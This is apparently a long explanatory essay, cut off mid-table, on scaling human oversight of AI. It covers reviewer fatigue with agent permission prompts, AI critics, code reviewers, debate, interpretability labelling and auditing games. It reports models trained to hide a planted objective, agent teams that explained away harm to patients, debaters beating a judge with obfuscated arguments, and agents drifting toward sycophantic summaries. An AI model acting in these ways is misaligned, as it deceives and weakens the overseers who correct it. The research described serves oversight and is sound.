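Reviewing each command could in principle catch problems that approving a plan misses. A plan to "remove unused files" doesn't list the files, and the agent may depart from the plan once it has started. Developers may therefore need to write limits into the plan and have a classifier check the commands against them. This would combine users' attention to plans with the benefit that Yang and colleagues found from stating the rules, although nobody seems to have tested the two together.

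There is also some evidence against leaving decisions to broad rules made in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The policies participants wrote in advance about which consequences to allow blocked less overreach than either having a person approve each action or having an AI model decide on each one. Writing a good policy for a whole day is hard, probably harder than saying which files an agent may delete in one task. Per-item approval didn't do well either, since a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

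Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. They also want users to be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. A user who rejects a command to delete a folder may mean that it is the wrong folder, or that the agent shouldn't delete anything. After a plain "no", the agent has to guess which, and if it guesses wrong, the user will have to reject the same idea again in another form.

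### Supporting the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond causing tiredness at the end of a session, long use of AI systems weakens the attention, judgment and technical skill needed to oversee them. They want the companies that develop agents and the organisations that use them to design the work around what reviewers can manage.

Some of their proposals reduce the number of decisions. A developer can set limits within which the agent acts freely, have software check whatever needs no judgment, and group related actions for the user to review together. Auto mode already does the first two. Other proposals slow the user down when a decision matters. For example, users might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state an assumption their approval depends on.

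Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise without AI, and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from the result. The last is awkward for coding agents, because the person at the prompt usually wants the task finished. Paying a second person to approve every command would be wasteful, but it could make sense for the few changes that affect production systems.

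The tester experiment suggests that if a break completely restored testers' attention, they would block 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. Most dangerous commands would still get through, so proposals that change what people review, or how they review it, have more room to help.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, as Naito does for institutions, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. This would fix the main weakness of Anthropic's experiment, because the reviewers would be working on their own projects. If a company with 200 developers planted one harmless fake per developer each week, it would have about 10,000 results in a year. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure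 without reviewing any better.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tester experiment can't settle this because it followed people within a session, not over months of use.

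Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers who approve whatever reads smoothly will teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This would be the same failure as ChatGPT's sycophancy, with permission prompts in place of the thumbs-up button. They don't report a case where this loop has occurred.

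The proposals that add friction also depend on users tolerating it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much. Claude Code's users could already avoid the ordinary prompts by changing a setting, and in a quarter of interactive sessions they had done so from the start. A prompt that also asked them to explain their reasoning would probably lead more of them to switch it off, unless their employer prevented that or the prompt appeared only a few times a week.

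## AI critics and debate: helping people judge more and harder work

Some of the testers who approved dangerous commands probably didn't understand what those commands would do. A model could explain a command and its risks and leave the decision to the person. Researchers in scalable oversight study this kind of help, as well as debates between models that a human judges.

### Too many items, or items too hard to judge

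Most discussions of scalable oversight concern items that are too hard for people to judge, such as a plan by a very capable model whose consequences no person can work out. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that the more central case is a model that takes a great many actions. People could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending more time than the developer can spare for each.

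Suppose a developer's agents make 10,000 code changes a month, and ruling out a hidden flaw in one of them takes a reviewer a week. Reviewers could check any one change, but checking all of them would take about 2,700 people. Shlegeris expects the first dangerous models to be not much smarter than humans. He finds it very plausible that a reviewer with an ordinary amount of time would miss one of their harmful actions, but implausible that a project's whole staff would miss it if they all investigated. Difficulty and volume become the same problem only when checking one action would use up the project's entire budget.

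He also questions whether developers should keep collecting large numbers of quick judgments. If larger models learn more from each example, a few expensive labels might train them better than many cheap ones. With 1,000 reviewer-hours, a developer could buy 60,000 one-minute judgments or 1,000 one-hour judgments. Suppose the quick ones are right 70% of the time and the careful ones 95%. If the mistakes are random, a judgment that is right with probability a is worth roughly (2a − 1)² of a perfect one:

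quick: 60,000 × 0.4² = 9,600

careful: 1,000 × 0.9² = 810

On these assumptions, the quick judgments are worth about twelve times as much. They lose that advantage if the mistakes aren't random. A reviewer with one minute will pass nearly every well-hidden flaw, and 60,000 such judgments would teach the model that well-hidden flaws are acceptable. So the choice depends on what a reviewer can find in a minute. A developer could measure this by having people review the same few hundred items both ways.

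Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput (the number of labels a budget buys) from latency (the delay before each label arrives). He adds that late labels make training worse when the model is constantly changing.

### CriticGPT and the bugs that contractors missed

OpenAI tested AI help with checking code, a task where both problems arise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which they called CriticGPT, to read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then comment on the parts that looked wrong.

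Training a critic requires knowing whether its criticisms are right, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors tested their bugs on an existing AI critic and aimed for ones it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description of the bug. Because they had inserted the bug themselves, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

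For comparison, other contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT reviewed the same kind of answer without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time.

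The second figure is the better guide to real use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may differ from the mistakes models make naturally. But the second figure is biased too. A person had already caught each of the natural errors in the test, so they were easier than average for people to find.

McAleese and colleagues thought the biggest reason the contractors had done worse was that they wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They ranked gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, second, and the difficulty of some bugs third. If they are right, much of what CriticGPT added was thoroughness, which people could in principle have supplied with more time and patience.

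It also invented bugs. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real problem, and the more likely it was to include a false one or a trivial complaint. To control this, the researchers had the software generate 28 candidate critiques per answer and choose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also invent more. At the usual setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages. It invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than people did. The researchers did not know which balance between catching and inventing bugs would be best for training.

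In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. People mainly helped by removing invented bugs. The edited critiques contained fewer of these than CriticGPT's, but more than those people wrote alone.

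The result most relevant to volume came from ChatGPT's training data. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers, mostly without code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

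The answers that CriticGPT flagged were presumably worse than average, and some reviewers may have believed a wrong critique, so the difference doesn't measure how much better people judge with help. But a developer who can recheck 1,000 answers would find about 240 apparent problems by rechecking flagged ones, compared with about 60 without using the flags. As with other forms of escalation, nobody rechecks the bad answers that the critic fails to flag.

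McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved labels produces a better model, because that would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic can introduce consistent new errors while removing human ones. The code was also short and included no multi-file projects.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the case for fewer comments

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that the amount of AI-written code soon exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. By late 2025, OpenAI had a model reviewing every pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) in its internal repositories, as well as more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. If people spent 50 minutes on each outside request, as CriticGPT's contractors did on a much shorter piece of code, the work would take about 17,000 full-time staff. But those requests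 come from many organisations with their own developers, so the total doesn't show that any one of them had too few people to review its own.

Unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, both abilities helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines.

The team chose precision over recall. Precision is the share of comments that are correct, and recall is the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds. Developers stop using a tool that bothers them with false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues argue, and a tool that nobody uses protects nobody. They want the reviewer to comment when this value is high:

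chance of being right × cost avoided − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. A false alarm wastes 20 minutes on top of the time spent checking it.

| Possible problem | Time saved if the comment is right | Time to check | Comment pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake in a note | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Never pays |
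| Ordinary bug | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 21% |
| Ordinary bug, hard to confirm | 2 hours | 1 hour | 57% |
| Security hole | 100 hours | 1 hour | 1.3% |

The rule supports silence about trivial matters, but it implies that the reviewer should report a possible security hole even when the warning is probably wrong. Applying the same preference for precision to every kind of problem would suppress such warnings. OpenAI lets developers give the reviewer their own instructions for a repository or part of one, which helps if they know in advance where the dangerous code is.

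The hour in the table comes from experience that Trębacz (2025) described in a talk of the same title. Several times, a comment on her own code looked wrong, and she found after an hour's investigation that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. AI help gives people fewer places to look, but each may still need expert attention.

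For training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance. A model that scores code during training can raise many false alarms, since no developer has to read them, and it can use extra information about the task that a reviewer of real code doesn't have. They warn against using the same reviewer for training and for real code, because a code-writing model trained to score well with an oversensitive reviewer might become overcautious.

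When the reviewer left a comment, the author changed the code 52.7% of the time. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Both figures suggest developers found it useful, but people choose whether to react, and an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a needless one. Neither figure includes bugs the reviewer didn't mention.

Those omissions matter more as developers come to rely on the tool. Trębacz said people at OpenAI were already starting to treat a clean review as a sign that code was safe to deploy. The team had seen fewer merged changes that later needed fixing, which is evidence against a serious problem so far. This measure is imperfect because a subtle vulnerability may go unnoticed for years.

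OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing agent are also the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that the agent had written alone, and 46% of those comments led to changes, compared with 53% for comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But if the model has a blind spot, it may write a bug and then miss it in review, leaving no comment to count. In their controlled test, which used bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human code than of those in the agent's code. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, an online forum post, objects more generally that this kind of safety argument is circular, because it relies on a safe assistant to help show that a system is safe, and no one has yet shown how to build that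 assistant.

Google still involves people in most of its code. In April 2026 it said that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers must approve, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but humans remain involved.

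An engineer can steer an agent without checking what it wrote, so the 88% doesn't measure how closely anyone read the code. But it is evidence against the idea that people are already too slow to take part. An engineer who has guided a change knows its purpose and can probably judge it faster than a stranger could.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

To test whether AI help lets people judge things beyond their own ability, researchers need questions that are too hard for the participants but have known answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task that specialists can do but non-specialists and the current model cannot. Non-specialists then try to get good answers from the model without help from specialists. Finally, researchers use the specialists' knowledge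 to check the answers.

They tried this on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the answer keys in place of the specialists. MMLU contains exam questions from many academic subjects. QuALITY asks about long passages of text, and the researchers limited the time so that participants couldn't read the passages carefully. The two tests correspond roughly to the two problems. People get MMLU questions wrong because they don't know enough, whereas nearly anyone could answer a QuALITY question with enough time to read.

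Participants talked to an AI assistant that they knew could be wrong. On both tests, they did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and better than they did without it. They must therefore have recognised some of the assistant's mistakes, even on subjects they couldn't have handled by themselves.

Bowman and colleagues present this method, the simplest possible, as a proof of concept. The assistant made mistakes but wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A model trained on people's approval may learn to sound convincing when it is wrong, as the reward-model experiments showed, and a person talking with one assistant has no opponent to point out its errors.

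### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding that opponent in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models take opposite sides of a question and argue in turn, and a person who knows less than either decides which model won. Each model receives a reward for winning. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one, so the best way to win is to tell the truth.

A debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose one model defends a conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, and a second model, the critic, says the argument contains a mistake. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left (because 2¹⁰ is 1,024), and the judge only has to decide whether that step is correct. Doubling the length of the argument adds one more round.

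Debate works if the honest model can find the mistake. But it may detect that a conclusion is wrong without being able to locate the faulty step, and a dishonest opponent can exploit this with long arguments that researchers call obfuscated arguments. The judge then sees a series of steps that all look fine and has little reason to believe the honest model. Splitting the argument into parts solves the problem of length, but it doesn't help when the flaw is too subtle for either model to point to.

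Most early experiments were much simpler. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY questions with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judges saw only the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because skilful debaters might have misled them more.

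These judges lacked information rather than ability, since any of them could have read the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with AI models as the judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it at random. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. But compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, the results were mixed.

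The evidence for debate is strongest when the judge lacks time or information, and weaker when the judge lacks skill. McAleese and colleagues complained that debate research had relied mainly on multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories, which is partly why they chose code for CriticGPT. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) write that researchers had tested debate in ways that don't carry over to other methods, so nobody could compare debate with those methods fairly.

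*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examined how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. The researchers treated oversight as a game between a weaker AI overseer and a stronger system, and rated the players by Elo, the system used in chess. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead in general ability, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10% of the time in code auditing. A chess player 400 points behind should score about 9%. On these figures, debate gives a weak overseer real help, but in code auditing the overseer succeeds only about as often as the gap in ability would suggest.

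Even so, an overseer that succeeds half the time is a poor safeguard for any single important decision. These rates come from games between models, with no human judges, so they don't show how often people would succeed. The study does measure how large a gap in ability the method can tolerate, whereas earlier studies mostly tested whether a method helps at all.

### What a debate costs per item

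Debate makes each judgment better, but it doesn't necessarily make it faster. The judge has to read both sides, which takes longer than a quick look at one answer, though perhaps less time than a thorough investigation. Suppose a model has produced a million answers, and judging a debate takes ten minutes:

| What people do | Items they judge | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Look at every answer for one minute | 1,000,000 | 9 |
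| Judge a debate about every answer | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| Review every answer for 50 minutes, without help | 1,000,000 | 463 |
| Judge debates about a random sample | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Judge debates to train a reward model | 10,000 | 0.9 |

If judging a debate takes ten minutes, a developer who now spends one minute reviewing each answer would need ten times as many people to judge debates about all of them. A developer who would otherwise need 50 minutes to judge each answer properly would save four fifths of the work, but would still have to pay for 93 person-years.

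Large savings come only from judging fewer items. A sample of 1,000 debates would measure how often the model answers hard questions incorrectly, a rate that quick looks might badly underestimate. Like any audit sample, though, it would miss most individual mistakes. A reward model trained on debate verdicts could score every answer, but it would also repeat any mistakes the debaters had persuaded the judges to make.

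CriticGPT and OpenAI's code reviewer reduce the amount people have to review more directly. The models read everything and people see only the comments, which saves time because nobody reads the code that passes without comment.

### Experts who took the agent's side

All these designs assume that the person who gets help still makes the judgment. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested that assumption at Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish cause from coincidence. Each used Claude Code to help analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

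The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

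Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued against them than when it agreed. Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

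The result for the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference there was also randomly assigned, and it moved the recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. That is a weakness, though a gap as large as 86% to 50% is unlikely to depend on choices in the analysis.

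None of these people was wrong to agree, since both options were reasonable. Someone with no strong view may sensibly accept a colleague's preference. The agent may also have improved the work in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

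The harm appears when many people consult the same model. Ten analysts who decide independently may disagree, which shows that the evidence is unclear. If all ten use an agent with the same preference, most of them will probably agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An organisation that has several people review an AI system with help from one model could therefore lose much of the benefit of having several reviewers. Reading the reviewers' explanations might not reveal the model's influence, because most of the participants in this study never mentioned the agent.

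The agent's role here closely resembles consultancy in the debate experiments, where one model argues for an answer chosen at random. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest having agents ask for the user's own view first, or give the strongest arguments for both sides, which would be closer to debate. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight”* had proposed a stricter safeguard of deploying a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI assistance. That would preserve an independent opinion, but it would require the unaided review that the assistant was meant to make unnecessary. A developer could probably do this for decisions about releasing a model, but not for every pull request.

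### AI teams that check less

When people are short of time, developers can also have AI agents review one another. For example, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies certain actions in place of the user. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that there can be less checking when more agents are involved.

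They gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team, consisting of a project manager and eight coders who all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Both goals could not be met at once. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 against $500 for sending a patient home. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost is at least:

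(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and the researchers compared the choices of teams with those of single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer can't predict a team's behavior from a single agent's, or from a team's behavior on another task.

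Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. In each version, a coder could finish only after the reviewer approved the work. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

To find out why, they had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams that did notice a problem were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people.

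On average across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. When the researchers adjusted statistically for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of it. This is good evidence that the behaviours explain the gap on the sepsis task, but on the recommender they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

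Each coder had written one of eight modules, and a module could be correct by itself while the complete program let patients die. Agents that reviewed one module at a time could therefore check all eight and still miss the failure. In ImageNet's audit, too, more checks of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Teams with both caught about 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams. The lead alone raised the figure by 26 points and the document alone by 15. The lead seems to help by getting someone to test the complete program. The document had little effect on testing and probably made the coders more cautious. In a third set of tasks, writing proposals for consulting clients, an AI judge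 rated the work of teams running on Opus 4.1 higher when they had an independent ethics lead.

All the models came from Anthropic. The researchers treated the single agent's behaviour as the standard, which assumes that the agent made a sensible trade between lives and money. They tested only AI agents in the lead's role. A developer could instead give that role to a person, who would have one complete program to test rather than eight modules to read.

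## Interpretability: explaining millions of features and auditing a model

While code reviewers and debate judges look at what a model produces, interpretability researchers study the computation inside it, partly because its answers may not show everything that is wrong with it. They also have too much to review, since a model has far more internal parts than anyone has examined.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons, and the number that a neuron produces for a token is its activation. One neuron might have high activations on the names of ships and low ones elsewhere. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Qwen3-32B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, has about 1.6 million.

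Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Many researchers therefore study features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons at once, that stands for a concept. To find features, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity at each token as a sum:

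activity ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + … + fₙ × dₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is present at this token. Training keeps nearly all the f values at zero, so the sum uses only a few features at a time.

In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Labeling them by hand at five minutes each would take about 1,600 person-years, and people would have to start again for the next model.

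The researchers choose the number of features. Anthropic also trained versions with about one million and four million features on the same layer, so the figure of 34 million partly reflects how finely the researchers divided up that layer's activity.

### How GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons

Researchers used to work out what a neuron does by looking through the text that activates it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* says this "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-2 is much smaller, and at ten minutes per neuron, people could have explained all its neurons in about 28 person-years. OpenAI could have managed that much work but probably wouldn't have wanted to do it for a four-year-old model.

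Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do the work in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation such as "ships".
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some passages without the activations, and guesses the activation on each token. The researchers call this simulating the neuron.
3. Software compares the guesses with the real activations. The score is essentially the correlation between them, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the explanation didn't help at all.

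In this made-up example, the explanation is "ships":

| | The | ship | sank | near | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.86, which is a high score. Yet the neuron also responds strongly to sinking, and the explanation leaves that out.

This method has an advantage over AI judges that rate helpfulness or harm, because software can measure the real activations. If GPT-4 writes a plausible but wrong explanation, its guesses will usually be wrong too, so the score will be low.

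Most of the scores were low. OpenAI found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the most generous measure. The method did worse on larger models. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations, but people still wrote better explanations.

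GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron, but very few of the explanations were accurate. This may be because GPT-4 wasn't good enough, or because most neurons have no short explanation.

### Labels for a tenth of a cent

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call it infeasible for people to interpret every feature by hand. They work mostly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and built free software that writes and scores feature labels. One of their tests is simpler than simulation because a model only has to identify which of several passages activate the feature, rather than predict a number for every token.

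EleutherAI estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way:

| Who writes the labels | Total cost | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|
| People, at five minutes each and $15 an hour | $1.9 million | $1.25 |
| Earlier automatic methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.6 cents |
| Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |

The row for people is a rough calculation for comparison, and the other rows are EleutherAI's figures. At the Llama price, labelling 34 million features would cost about $29,000. EleutherAI's claim that labelling was infeasible was fair for a non-profit if it meant labelling by people, and its software then made the labels cheap to produce.

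### Whether the labels are right

EleutherAI also found that models' explanations were similar to people's. This is mildly reassuring, but a person and a model given the same passages may well draw the same wrong conclusion.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2. The first checked whether a neuron activates on all text that refers to the concept in its explanation, and only on that text. A neuron labelled "ships", for example, should respond to "ferry" and "frigate" but not to "shipment". The second changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the explanations implied.

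OpenAI had warned of both problems. Its explanations describe a correlation between text and a neuron's activation, so even one with a high score may fail on unfamiliar text. They also don't describe the effects of that activation. A neuron that activates on full stops might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences.

Later work suggests that much of the trouble came from the tools. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that uses several AI agents to explain each neuron. It found meanings that a single attempt had missed, and its explanations matched the real activations significantly better.

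Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs developed from one idea. One began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another case, his software listed unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic. The neuron often detected that "boat" was about to come next, which the software missed because it examined only the preceding words.

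If Cammarata is right, researchers could study 1.6 million neurons directly instead of tens of millions of features. Reviewing the neurons at five minutes each would take about 76 person-years. But he calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what he counts as one job and which activations he ignores as too weak. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading labs' models, whose designs are secret.

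People could check a random sample of labels to estimate how often the labels are right and to correct the automatic scores. Checking 1,000 labels at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours. The sample would still almost certainly miss a single dangerously wrong label among 34 million.

### Hours on a single answer

Even a complete list of correct labels would not explain how the features work together to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing this, called an attribution graph.

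The researchers train a stand-in for parts of the model, made of up to 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then give it one prompt and draw a graph in which each point is a feature active on that prompt and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". The researchers can test the graph by changing a feature's strength inside the real model and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

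Software produces the graph, but a person has to interpret it. Anthropic said at the time that this took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. The research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that the method worked reliably on only about a quarter of the prompts studied and that the stand-in gave the same output as the model about half the time. The graphs also left much of the computation unexplained.

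A person who spends three hours on each prompt could study about 600 in a year and would get a satisfactory account of perhaps 150. Having 30 million labels ready would not raise these numbers much, because most of the time goes into understanding how the active features fit together. A developer could spend a few hours investigating one alarming answer, but could not do the same for each of the billions of messages that users send.

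### The auditing game

Auditors want to know whether a model has an objective or habit that its developers didn't intend. They can stop once they find one, so they don't have to explain the whole model. Anthropic tested how well people can find such an objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where one group of researchers planted an objective in a model and four other teams tried to discover it.

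The planted objective was to please reward models, even when users would not like the result. According to the newsletter, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it on conversations in which it exploited 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just 47 habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal any of this.

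Three of the four teams found the objective. Two had a sparse autoencoder and soon came across features related to reward-model bias. The third had no autoencoder but could read the training data and write the start of the model's answers. It began an answer with the opening of a private note, "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and let the model finish the sentence. The team that failed had only the access that a paying customer gets.

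The teams looked at features that were active in suspicious places, so nobody had to read millions of feature labels. A roughly correct label was enough to suggest what to test next. This audit didn't depend on explaining every feature, which may well be impossible.

Four teams are too few to show which tool works best, since the losing team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The invented documents also made the search easier, because anyone who found them could read what the model had learned. A company whose model had learned a bad behavior by accident would probably have no such document.

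### Agents as auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) applies the argument from scale to audits too. Audits take a lot of researchers' time, and people without AI help may fall behind as the number of models grows and each one needs more checking. If a thorough audit took ten people a month and a company released twelve models a year, it would need about ten full-time auditors, which is a small expense for a leading lab. The argument is stronger when applied to how much each audit has to check, because no number of auditors can try every situation a model might encounter.

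Anthropic had a reason besides cost to use AI agents. People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers can't easily use them to compare tools. An AI agent can be restarted with no memory of the answer as often as researchers like.

The company built three agents:

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
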